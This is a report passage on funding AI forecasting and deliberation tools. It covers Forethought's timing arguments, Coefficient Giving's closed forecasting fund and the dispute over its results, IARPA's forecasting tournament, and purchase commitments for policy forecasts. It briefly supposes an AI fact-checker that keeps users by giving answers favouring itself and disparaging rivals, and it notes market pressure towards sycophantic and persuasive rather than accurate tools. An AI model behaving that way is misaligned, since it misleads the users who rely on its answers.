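Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* extends the objection to a time when AI does much of the designing, programming and testing of the tools. Forethought thinks the quality of general models was the main obstacle until about two years before the article. It is now fairly confident that developers could build some very useful applications on existing models but haven't yet put in the work. As AI takes over that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly.

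The main constraints would then be computing power, trust and ground truth (a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right). Automated researchers need computing power to run, to do experiments and perhaps to train specialised models. This favours AI companies and other rich organisations, whose incentives may be worse than a charity's. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that smaller organisations publish evaluations of other people's tools, which could cost less than building their own.

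It makes sense for a funder to delay work that will become cheap, but not work that depends on people's time. Suppose a deliberation tool costs $1 million to program today and AI could do the job for $50,000 in two years. A funder who waits saves $950,000 but loses two years of use. At the costs assumed earlier, surveying the participants in 500 deliberations would also cost $1 million. AI that is better at programming would not reduce that cost, because 50,000 people would still have to spend an hour each. Forethought therefore recommends collecting human judgements now, and recording researchers' discussions as they happen so that future systems can learn from them.

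People also take time to trust a tool, and waiting could leave them with a worse one. An early fact-checker might win users before a better one exists, then keep them by giving answers that favor it and disparage its rivals. Forethought wants tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can learn which ones deserve trust. It also points out that some tool will come first anyway. If the people most worried about misplaced trust hold back, someone else will build the first one.

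This changes what a funder should pay for. Forethought thinks forecasting probably already attracts enough investor interest, so it suggests funding work on data, such as training models only on text from before a certain date. Tools that track misinformation now require editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible developers are more likely to have. Forethought worries that automation will remove this advantage, so that anyone who can pay for computing power could build a convincing rival. In philosophy, automated research would increase the risk that training makes a tool persuasive instead of accurate, so a funder would do better to start with ways to evaluate the tools.

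Forethought says its basic points hold even if AI only makes human developers much faster, but its advice on timing depends on how soon that happens. If programming stays expensive for another decade, a funder who pays only for data and evaluation will have few tools to use them in.

### Whether funding would speed up dangerous AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI fear that subsidies for these tools could speed up its development. A system that forecasts accurately might also predict which AI experiments will succeed, and companies could use those predictions to build more powerful models before anyone knows how to make them safe.

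Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply in their Forethought appendices that the risk depends on the tool. They expect automated negotiation, which is peripheral to AI research, to have a very small overall effect on the pace of that research. It could speed it up by adding to the excitement about AI and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away. Other tools could matter more, because automating research in one field may help to automate it in another. For those tools, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool early against the benefit of more time to prepare for advanced AI. They don't estimate either benefit, and they acknowledge that people disagree about how harmful faster progress would be.

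Tests and training data can have the same side effect. The main Forethought paper warns in a note that training a model to do well on one test may also improve its other abilities, and recommends tests with less of this effect. Partly for this reason, Finnveden advises against funding research on training models mainly on AI-generated text. Such training would help with long-range forecasting experiments, but it would also be very useful for building more capable AI, and he expects AI companies to work on it anyway.

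All these replies come from people who want more funding for the tools. They also prefer speeding up helpful applications to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because a group can speed up an application without everyone's agreement. But this also means that a group that misjudges a tool could speed up something dangerous without anyone else agreeing to it.

A $10 million programme is tiny compared with what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing, so its spending alone could hardly change the pace of AI. It could do more harm by discovering a training method that AI companies then copy. They would all want a method that made models better at planning research, but they would find little to copy in a tool that helps a council consult residents about a bypass.

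## Philanthropic funding and the dispute over its results

A foundation doesn't need to sell forecasts or please users, so it can pay for tools that buyers neglect. The largest known grants for forecasting came from Coefficient Giving, which closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026. Within weeks, forecasters and donors were publicly arguing about whether a decade of such grants had achieved anything.

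### What Coefficient Giving paid for

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name in November 2025, made its first forecasting grants in 2015. It made forecasting an official focus area in February 2024, with two full-time staff, according to the announcement by Tereick (2024), who led the team. Its web page *Forecasting*, which predates the name change, lists 31 grants worth more than $44 million. An earlier version lists 22 grants worth more than $26 million, so the next nine came to about $18 million, or roughly $2 million each. These figures exclude pledges.

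Little of this money clearly paid for AI tools. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records $10,080,000 in general support for the institute, which runs ForecastBench but can also spend the money on surveying experts and studying human forecasters. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* (2026) lists a $5.5 million grant in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, to develop the Metaculus platform. Together these two grants equal about 35% of the $44 million. The clearest grant for an AI tool, listed in Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch*, was $356,000 in May 2025 for research on automating the writing of forecasting questions, which is less than 1% of the total.

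The FutureSearch grant shows how a donor can get around the problem Arrow described, that competitors can copy a finding at little cost. The donor paid for the research in advance, on the understanding that anyone could use the results for free. The donor also lists Mantic among the projects it has supported, without giving the amount, so AI forecasting companies did not make their recent progress on commercial funding alone.

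A programme's name is a poor guide to what its grants paid for. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute and a university laboratory $100,000 to test how well language models forecast, but the money came from its programme on the risks of advanced AI. A total based only on the forecasting programme would omit this grant and include millions of dollars for human forecasting tournaments.

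### The call for AI tools

Coefficient Giving's call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools came closer to dedicated funding. The funder announced it in its December 2025 newsletter and stopped taking proposals two months later. Typical grants would be $100,000 to $1 million. The planned total of $8–10 million would have paid for 16 to 20 projects at $500,000 each.

Coefficient Giving expected to fund more work on forecasting than on other kinds of reasoning, because it was more confident about what forecasting tools should look like. It preferred non-profit applicants and held companies to a higher standard. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that people who make important decisions wanted the tool, which suggests the funder had considered the risk that the tool would go unused.

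Coefficient Giving also made the call because it thought that mild sycophancy often pleases users and that market forces would therefore keep encouraging it. It hoped that regularly updated public scores would start a "race to the top" among AI developers. A $100,000 test could then lead a company to spend millions of its own money on improving its score. This works only if customers or journalists follow the scores, and users who enjoy flattery have little reason to look them up.

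### A closure without a public explanation

Coefficient Giving has not said publicly why it closed the fund. The 25 February notice to applicants doesn't include a reason, and neither does the fund's page, which Coefficient Giving is keeping online until the end of 2026. It also doesn't appear to have published a list of the projects it chose from the call.

A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the closure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which came out between the notice and the closure, reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The letter doesn't mention the closure, so any explanation drawn from it is a guess, but it describes two pressures that could have led to the decision. Grantmakers'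 time is scarce, and the forecasting staff may have been more useful elsewhere. The organisation has also tried to move money between causes until an extra dollar does about as much good in each, and its leadership may have concluded that forecasting did less good per dollar.

The letter itself draws on forecasting research. The chief executive cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that AI models have reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts predicted. This finding was useful to him partly because it showed that good forecasters had been wrong. He adds that people who expected rapid progress towards human-level AI have been more accurate than he was.

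The closure may also have changed less than it seems, since key forecasting grants continue through other funds. A forecasting project that applies to a fund for AI risks now has to compete with work on AI safety. This competition could raise the standard of the grants, as one participant in the later dispute hoped. But a tool that helps a town discuss a bypass would have a weaker case for such funding than one that predicts the danger from a new AI model.

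People who know these grants well often depend on them, so frank assessments are rare. Sempere (2026) wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that he felt a bit freer to speak about the programme because the funder would not renew a grant related to his forecasting newsletter.

### Stipends, prizes and seed money

Push funding pays for work in advance, as grants do, while pull funding pays for results, as prizes do. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps people start new projects and organisations, has used both to fund AI tools that support human reasoning.

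In 2025 it ran a twelve-week fellowship for people who wanted to build such tools. Each fellow received $25,000 to $50,000 and office space in the San Francisco Bay Area, and could present their work to potential funders at the end. The announcement does not give the number of fellows, so the total cost can't be calculated from it.

Sempere describes a scenario-planning tool by Gordon Brander, whom he met there. Brander used AI coding assistants to build a first version while Sempere was travelling around the United States. The tool, a strategic application, asks the user questions about a possible future, then analyses the forces at work and the connections between them. Brander built it quickly, which suggests that a stipend can buy a working prototype. However, Sempere was recommending projects he likes, and he cites no test of whether the tool improves anyone's plans.

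FLF's 2026 competition offered prizes of $5,000–50,000 for ways of using AI to build reliable bodies of evidence on difficult questions. Its three test cases were the origin of COVID-19, whether a particle accelerator could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. A tool that only gives a verdict would be of limited use on the first question. Six analysts had already studied the same evidence about COVID-19 using Bayesian methods, which turn each piece of evidence into a change in the odds. The highest odds they reached were about 10²³ times the lowest. A reader needs to find the assumptions on which the analysts disagreed, and FLF wanted entrants to record how each claim depended on its sources.

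The judges also asked whether an entry would get better as AI improved and whether other people could build on it. An entry that improved with AI would be less likely to become obsolete when the next general model came out, a danger implied by Sutton's bitter lesson. FLF set aside about $200,000 and reported on 1 October 2026 that it had awarded slightly more.

A prize protects the donor from paying for failed work, but entrants who lose go unpaid. Even for a winner, a $5,000 prize covers only 50 hours of work at $100 an hour. Prizes therefore suit people with savings or another job better than they suit a non-profit with salaries to pay. FLF partly offset this by offering some entrants a chance of further paid work, and it estimated that a $50,000 winner had a 75% chance of such an offer.

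EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them as grants, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 with a seed grant of about $1 million. The fund mainly supports AI safety and governance and lists forecasting as a supporting field. It has not yet reported any forecasting grants, so none of the seed money counts as dedicated forecasting funding. Most of its grants will be under $150,000, enough to start a small tool but probably not to maintain one for years.

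| Funder and programme | Years | Pledged | Awarded | Purpose | Share for AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, forecasting programme | 2015–2025 | | Over $44 million | Platforms, research, tournaments and tools | Small where known |
| Open Philanthropy, AI-risk programme | By 2025 | | $100,000 | Test of AI forecasters | All |
| Coefficient Giving, call for proposals | 2026 | $8–10 million, later reduced | Not published | AI forecasting and sound reasoning | Most, with some research |
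| Future of Life Foundation, fellowship | 2025 | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | Total not published | Prototypes and project plans | Most |
| FLF, competition | 2026 | About $200,000 | Over $200,000 | AI methods for weighing evidence | All |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | 2026 | About $1 million | None reported for forecasting | Mainly AI safety and governance | Unknown |

All the amounts in the table are one-off sums. Only about $656,000 is both published and clearly for AI tools. It covers the prizes, the test of AI forecasters and the grant to FutureSearch. The true total must be much higher, since it would also include the fellowship, the support for Mantic, any money eventually awarded through the call and the institute's spending on ForecastBench. Other donors, such as Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Cosmos Institute, may also have made grants that qualify.

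### Whether money is the shortage

The field may need capable organisations more than it needs money. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If 0.1% of the lower figure went to epistemic and strategic applications, they would receive $37 million a year. EA Funds thinks donors would then struggle to find organisations able to spend the money well, and it recommends making many small grants now, before the large sums arrive. It was raising money for such grants, so it had an interest in the argument.

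Coefficient Giving's experience gives the argument some support. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began as a side project. The first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Coefficient Giving cites this as an early grant that paid off, but a list of successes doesn't show how many similar grants failed.

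If organisations are scarcer than money, a funder that announces $10 million may receive too few good proposals to spend it on. That could be why Coefficient Giving expected to support fewer projects than planned, though winding down the fund would explain it equally well. A donor who wanted to address the shortage would have to recruit founders as well as provide money. According to the CEO's letter, helping to start a new organisation initially takes far more staff time per dollar than supporting an existing one.

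### The case against forecasting grants

In spring 2026, after the fund had closed, a former top-ranked trader on the play-money prediction market Manifold urged effective altruist donors to stop funding forecasting, on which he said they had already spent nearly $100 million. He compared forecasting's record with the results of other causes, such as hens freed from cages and roughly 200,000 lives saved by a single malaria charity. He could find little sign that a forecast had led anyone to a demonstrably better decision about anything as important.

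He compared forecasting to blockchain, saying that admirers of both look for problems to solve with them. He thought donors keep funding forecasting because it is part of their social culture and because it is fun, which lets people feel productive while playing a game. If forecasts were really useful, he argued, most of the money would pay teams to answer important questions, but it had gone to platforms and software. He had made money on prediction markets and would gain status if people valued forecasting more, so he was arguing against his own interest.

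A defender could reply that donors expect most speculative grants to fail and hope that one large success will make up for the rest. He accepted this reasoning, but said donors who rely on it must stop if the success doesn't come. How soon they should stop depends on the odds they expected. If each of 31 independent grants had a 3% chance of a large success, all of them would fail 39% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, all would fail about 4% of the time. A record without any visible success should therefore trouble a donor who expected 10% odds much more than one who expected 3%.

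The $100 million was an estimate, and he said during the argument that he might add up the individual grants to check it. It includes investments in companies such as Manifold, and an investor may get that money back. The funder's own page shows $44 million, so more than half of the total would have to come from other donors, the funder's other programmes or later grants.

The participants also disagreed about annual spending. One guessed that donors concerned with AI and the long-term future spend about $10 million a year on forecasting, even counting METR's work and AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The Manifold trader thought the figure was closer to $25 million, because Coefficient Giving's other funds also pay for forecasting. Another participant put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. If that is right, $10 million is too low for 2025, and $25 million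 would require about $9 million from other sources. Nobody listed grants to support either estimate, and both cover all kinds of forecasting, so neither shows how much donors spend on AI tools.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute answered at length and disclosed that he had co-founded it. He said that the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models, and that it had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details were confidential. His public evidence was mostly citations, in sources such as the *International AI Safety Report* and major newspapers, and contacts with bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office.

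The chief executive gave one public example of forecasts influencing a specific decision. In a tournament about threats to human survival, forecasters predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks. He said this was part of the reason Coefficient Giving asked researchers to propose better benchmarks. The tournament apparently influenced what a large foundation paid for, but that foundation also funds the institute, so the example doesn't show that an unconnected organisation would act on the institute's forecasts.

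Confidentiality could reasonably explain the lack of other examples, since national security officials seldom publish the advice they receive. The institute has described some cases privately to its funders, who can judge them, but it chose which ones. An independent reviewer could interview the officials, read the forecasts and publish a verdict without the details. That would give outsiders better evidence than citations, which show that people read a forecast but not that it improved their decisions.

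Even if the institute could prove its influence, people could still disagree about whether that influence was good. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. One reader thought this was absurdly low and suspected that the institute's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse. Someone who thought the estimate was about right would consider the same influence beneficial. The chief executive conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI, and said it would be more helpful if the institute could identify which experts to trust.

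He also objected to the comparison with malaria charities. He thought donors should compare the institute with think tanks and public data sources such as Our World in Data, which spread small benefits over many people. This comparison is fairer, but it lowers the standard of proof without showing that the institute meets even the lower one. He himself said that most attempts to measure the impact of think tanks had disappointed him. Another reader observed that the reply would be nearly empty without its AI examples, and concluded that the institute should compete with AI safety projects for money. The chief executive broadly agreed, because most of the institute's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research.

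### Putting a value on a better decision

An economist who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science research suggested a way to estimate the benefits of forecasting. Forecasters could pool the cases they cannot publish, work out how much of each organisation's spending the forecasts informed, and estimate how much the forecasts improved that spending.

Suppose an agency spends $10 billion a year, and forecasts inform 1% of that and make that portion 5% more valuable. The gain is $5 million a year, enough to pay for a sizeable forecasting team. If forecasts inform only 0.1% of the spending and make that portion 1% more valuable, the gain is $100,000 a year. Both sets of numbers sound plausible, yet the first gain is 50 times the second. The Manifold trader replied that people are very bad at estimating small percentages.

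The economist answered that the first percentage need not be a guess, because an agency can record which of its programmes used forecasts. The second is harder to find because nobody sees how the same programme would have gone without the forecast. She knew of no completed randomised trial, though she was running one. She also expected the vast majority of organisations that showed an interest in forecasting to do nothing substantive with it. This was an admission against her own side, since she said she works on forecasting without pay because she believes in it.

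### What weak results would mean

If the grants did achieve little, donors may have chosen the wrong projects. A forecaster at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation that has received grants, complained that the money went to large institutions and platforms instead of small experiments with new ways for organisations to make decisions. The Manifold trader called this kind of defence a cop-out, because supporters of any failed programme can say that someone else should have spent the money. The defence becomes a serious explanation only if the people making it name different projects in advance and those projects succeed.

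Decision-makers may also not want forecasts, as the founder of Inkling Markets found with his clients. Another participant answered that seat belts and childproof medicine caps were useful long before most people adopted them, and that forecasting might also need better distribution. The Manifold trader compared this to a start-up blaming poor sales on its marketing, and pointed out that chatbots spread quickly with little advertising. But chatbots help their users immediately, whereas a forecast may embarrass the official who asks for it and mainly benefit the public. In that case, adoption would probably be slow even if the forecasts were valuable. The seat-belt analogy is also weak because campaigners could cite deaths in car crashes, while supporters of forecasting have no comparable figures.

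The last possibility is that the benefits exist but nobody has measured them. One easily overlooked benefit is public testing. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, both recipients of large grants, run the main public tests of AI forecasters. Without such tests, a ministry could not tell a good system from a bad one, and Liang could not have shown that his cheap bot was better than those of well-funded companies. The value of these tests still depends on whether accurate forecasters help anyone make better decisions.

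Further grants could be worthwhile even if past ones had produced little. One participant imagined that $100 million of grants had produced only $10 million of value, but that another $10 million would raise the total value to $30 million. The new grant would return twice its cost, even though the programme as a whole would have lost money. A donor would need a reason to expect that improvement, and the best reason would be that the new grant funds something different from the old ones.

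AI tools might do better than earlier forecasting projects. When Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting programme in 2024, another experienced forecaster judged that most of its earlier forecasting grants were worth much less than its AI safety grants, but he listed AI products like FutureSearch's first among the forecasting work worth funding. The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. That would make forecasts easier to supply, but officials may still ignore those that contradict them, whatever the price.

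Cheap AI forecasts make it easier to test whether forecasts change grant decisions. A foundation could run the experiment on its own staff, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already make predictions about many of their grants. Suppose staff wrote down a provisional decision on each of 280 applications, then received an AI forecast for a random half of them. If they changed their minds 5% of the time without a forecast and 15% of the time with one, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 140 forecasts would cost $1,120 at $8 each. Learning whether the changed decisions were better would take several more years, and the foundation would have to follow up the applicants it rejected as well as those it funded.

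## Government funding and public purchasing

A national government can tax all 100 towns that would benefit from a flood forecast and publish it for them, so it is the standard funder of such a public good. But as a buyer, the government has its own interests. The minister who commissions the forecast may already have promised voters one of the two flood barriers. The department may also take a year to sign a contract with a new supplier.

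Politics can also stop a programme before it produces anything. In 2003 the US Congress blocked a plan by DARPA, the military's research agency, for a website where anyone with a credit card could bet on assassinations, coups and terrorist attacks. The Los Angeles Times article *America's top spies go up against a crowd* (2012) reports that lawmakers feared terrorists would profit from their own attacks. In 2010 a sister agency tried again with a programme that did not involve betting.

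### IARPA's forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds experimental research for US intelligence. One of its programmes looked for better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The official description, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists conditional probabilities among the programme's goals, so a public funder was seeking the kind of forecast that markets neglect.

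The Los Angeles Times put the budget at $50 million over four years, or $12.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme lists a little over $44 million in grants across a decade. IARPA's money mostly paid for studying human forecasters, though, so it doesn't count as dedicated funding for AI tools.

Five research teams competed from 2011 to 2013. Each recruited its own forecasters, sometimes as many as 2,000, and chose how to combine their answers. The intelligence agencies set more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The teams competed on Brier scores, added up over time as well as across questions, so a team gained by moving towards the right answer early.

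The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That method beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of untrained forecasters working alone by 60%. A 60% improvement would, for example, lower a Brier score from 0.30 to 0.12. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) puts the margin over the control group at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Mellers told Communications of the ACM that IARPA then suspended the other four teams' contracts and funded hers for two more years. IARPA may therefore have spent less than the planned $50 million.

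The project randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions, which let researchers estimate how much each method helped. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, as did having them work in teams or trade in a prediction market. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added a further 35% over a plain average.

One of these methods moves the average away from 50%. Suppose several forecasters each put the chance of a coup at 70%, and each knows something the others don't. Someone with all their evidence would probably be more confident than any of them. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, and squaring those odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. How far to move the average depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

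Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. Some experts thought these forecasters had been lucky and would do worse the next year, but their accuracy did not fall. In the second year, five teams of 12 beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. This account comes from the winners, but IARPA's decision to drop their rivals supports it.

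The project's best method had an average error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the 0.23 scored by a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. This comparison is the source of the common claim that superforecasters were 30% better than intelligence officers who had classified information. It does not show how superforecasters would have done against individual analysts or the agencies' written reports.

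### What the agencies did with it

The internal market ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020 and used points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market with ordinary intelligence analysis in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, put the same questions to the market, and concluded that the market was significantly more accurate. But the reports described likelihoods in words, so five analysts had to estimate the probabilities those words meant. Mandel (2019) disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. The five analysts had already given their own forecasts on the same questions, which could have affected how they read the reports.

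Even if the market was more accurate, the agencies hardly used it. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals. One estimated that only 10–20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the 25 knew of any attempt to put forecasts made by its method into a finished report.

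The market also had no agency to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis for all the agencies, took charge of it and later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a working system was outside their mandate to develop new methods, and funding ended in 2020.

Fifteen of the 25 interviewees in Samotin and colleagues' study cited bureaucratic politics as an obstacle. For example, analysts who had built careers on expert knowledge had no professional reason to adopt a tool that ignored rank. Fourteen said that decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and twelve said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or a lack of transparency. Many analysts also reportedly worry that a wrong numerical forecast will count against them in performance reviews.

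These counts are rough because the interviewers asked how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage and inferred the obstacles from the answers. They also found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts, and people who like forecasting may be quicker to blame bureaucrats than the forecasts. But some people did oppose the idea on principle. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA analyst, told the Los Angeles Times in 2012: "Crowds produce riots. Experts produce wisdom."

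The questions may have been part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo urging the US government to resume crowd forecasting, argues that IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance. Such questions were a sensible way to find the most accurate team, but an official deciding whether to impose sanctions gains little from a precise forecast of next month's oil price. The memo recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

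A public platform with similar aims has also closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER, at the University of Maryland, in 2022. According to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, INFER had seed funding from Open Philanthropy, and its team hoped to expand it to classified government sites. RAND (2024) reports that it took over the platform that year, aiming to lead the world in crowd forecasting on US policy questions. RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, and 183,752 written explanations, enough for about nine in ten forecasts. A lack of published reasoning, a real weakness of prediction markets, is therefore unlikely to explain the closure.

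IARPA's tournament still produced a public good. The findings are free to read, and researchers who test AI forecasters now use superforecasters as a benchmark. But IARPA funded the tournament to improve intelligence reports, and there is little sign that it did.

### Slow contracts

A developer who wants to sell a tool to an agency has to find someone with a budget, and then a legal way to be paid. The founder of Inkling Markets, whose other company built the RAND platform, says that developers need introductions from former senior officials even to get a meeting in Washington. Contracting then takes months, and sometimes fails because the agency has no suitable type of contract. He argues that an $8 million grant is small compared with the cost of getting a federal agency to use forecasts routinely. He has an interest in defending such grants, but his account fits what happened to the internal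 market, which worked technically but had nobody to run it.

Delays in government purchasing favour large suppliers. For example, a start-up that costs $100,000 a month to run and waits nine months for a $500,000 contract will have spent $900,000 before the first payment. A large consultancy can wait because other clients cover its salaries. The start-up may lose the sale even if its forecasting tool is better, or it may turn to hedge funds, which can buy within weeks.

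A public funder could reduce this risk by finding the agency that will use a tool before paying anyone to develop it, and by reserving part of the budget for the first few years of use. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends presenting forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods, such as scenario planning. That would make it less of a threat to analysts, but an official who dislikes a forecast could still leave it out of the report.

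### AI tools for officials and consultations

IARPA has since moved from combining human forecasts towards AI that assists analysts. In 2023 it launched REASON. According to *LLMs to Fill the Void*, REASON shows analysts relevant information they have not considered, including evidence against their conclusions, and checks their logic by comparing competing explanations and pointing out gaps. This makes it an epistemic application with dedicated funding, but IARPA does not appear to have published the total. REASON might meet less resistance than the market did, because it improves an analyst's own report instead of competing with it.

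British officials have had an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020. The UK government's best-known AI tool for public participation is Consult, built by its AI team, i.AI. Consult finds the main themes in responses to a public consultation and sorts each response by theme. Its first live use, in 2025, was on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The UK government said at the time that officials spent around 75,000 days a year analysing consultations, at a cost of £20 million.

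Savings on that scale make Consult easy to justify, because the departments that use it keep the benefit, but like the software in Fort Collins, it does only part of what a deliberation tool does. A conditional forecast that prevented a bad policy might be worth far more than those savings, but the public would benefit, while the department would pay for the forecast and perhaps lose its policy. A department can therefore underinvest for the same reason as a firm.

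The European Union has supported tools closer to deliberation. For its Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022, it ran a public platform on Decidim, a free software package for public participation, with automatic translation between its official languages. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, also funds groups of universities and companies that develop AI for public deliberation, including the ORBIS and AI4Deliberation projects. These grants pay for prototypes and trials. Another public body must then adopt and maintain the software, and the American forecasting market failed at that step.

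### Defence planning contracts

Armed forces also buy strategic applications. In March 2025 the US Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents to help military staff draft plans and test them in simulations. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Actual payments may be lower, and the contracts cover many uses besides planning, so counting the full $800 million as spending on strategic applications would overstate the total.

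A military planning tool fits the definition of a strategic application, but paying for one may do little to correct a market failure. Suppose a tool raises one country's chance of winning a disputed island from 50% to 60%, and the island is worth $10 billion to whoever holds it. The tool is worth $1 billion to that country and costs its rival $1 billion. If both countries buy similar tools, their chances return to 50% and both have lost the money they spent on them, like Hirshleifer's traders. But planning tools can also prevent harm. If a war over the island would cost the two sides $20 billion, and an unbiased simulation made war 10 percentage points less likely, the expected gain would be $2 billion.

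Secrecy makes it hard to tell which effect is larger. Outsiders cannot check whether the simulations are accurate or whether commanders ignore results they dislike. The same is true of the Forecasting Research Institute's confidential advice to security officials. Samotin and colleagues note that China and Russia are also adopting AI for national security, so each government has a reason to keep its best tools to itself.

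Whether government money helps the public is better judged by whether people outside the purchasing government can use the tool, the method or the results than by which agency paid. IARPA serves spy agencies, but its tournament paid for research that anyone can use, while a civilian ministry might keep its forecasts secret. On present evidence, outsiders cannot use the tools, methods or results from the defence contracts.

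### Paying for results

IARPA paid its teams in advance, which is push funding, and then dropped the ones that did badly. Pull funding, which pays only for results, leaves more of the risk with the developer. Suppose a forecasting method costs $2 million to develop and has a 25% chance of working. A grant costs the funder $2 million whether or not the method works. A prize for the same work must be at least $8 million for the developer to break even on average, because the developer will win only one time in four. The funder's average cost is the same, but it pays nothing for failures and doesn't have to guess in advance which developer is best. However, small developers may be unable to borrow $2 million for a project with a one-in-four chance of success.

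An advance purchase commitment is a form of pull funding in which the funder promises to buy a future product, or to add to what buyers pay for it, if the product meets agreed standards and customers want it. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to help supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children.

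A manufacturer that joined had to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could receive $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first 64 million of the 300 million doses. Over ten years, each company would receive about $1.28 billion in total, or an average of $4.25 a dose.

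Three conditions protected the donors. An independent committee had to confirm that a vaccine met the agreed standards. Poor countries had to request the vaccine, so manufacturers would earn nothing from one that nobody wanted. The price limit still applied after the extra payments ended. The World Bank also protected manufacturers by guaranteeing the donors' money.

Both companies' vaccines were already close to approval, so the commitment mainly encouraged them to build factories and accept a low price. It did not test whether such a promise can create a new product. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020, the final year. Similarly, AI forecasters already exist and cost little to run, so a commitment would mainly pay for evidence that their conditional forecasts work and for getting ministries to use them.

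### A purchase commitment for policy forecasts

Suppose a government sets aside $10 million for 500 questions about policies it is considering, or $20,000 a question. For each question, competing suppliers estimate an outcome with and without the policy and share the $20,000.

The contract would first have to specify who chooses the questions. Ministries know what they need to decide, but if they chose every question, they could avoid any that might embarrass them. Parliament's budget office or the national auditor could choose half. To show that it wanted the answer, a ministry could pay $1,000 of the cost from its own budget and state in its published decision how it had used the forecast. An official could still mention the forecast and then ignore it, but outsiders could compare the forecast with the decision.

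Scoring is harder because only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. Suppliers, like traders, would neglect the less likely case. The government could correct this by paying more for accuracy in that case. The table assumes that a carbon tax has a 10% chance of passing and that $16,000 of the $20,000 depends on accuracy.

| | Tax passes | Tax fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 90% |
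| Equal bonus for an accurate forecast | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Average value to the supplier | $1,600 | $14,400 |
| Adjusted bonus | $80,000 | $8,889 |
| Average value to the supplier | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The adjusted bonuses cost the government the same on average, and give the supplier equal reason to work on both forecasts. Someone has to estimate the chance that the tax will pass, but prediction markets are good at such questions. Because one outcome is weak evidence of skill, the government should base payment on average scores over large batches of questions. It should also pay only for accuracy beyond what it could get for a few dollars from a simple bot running on a general model.

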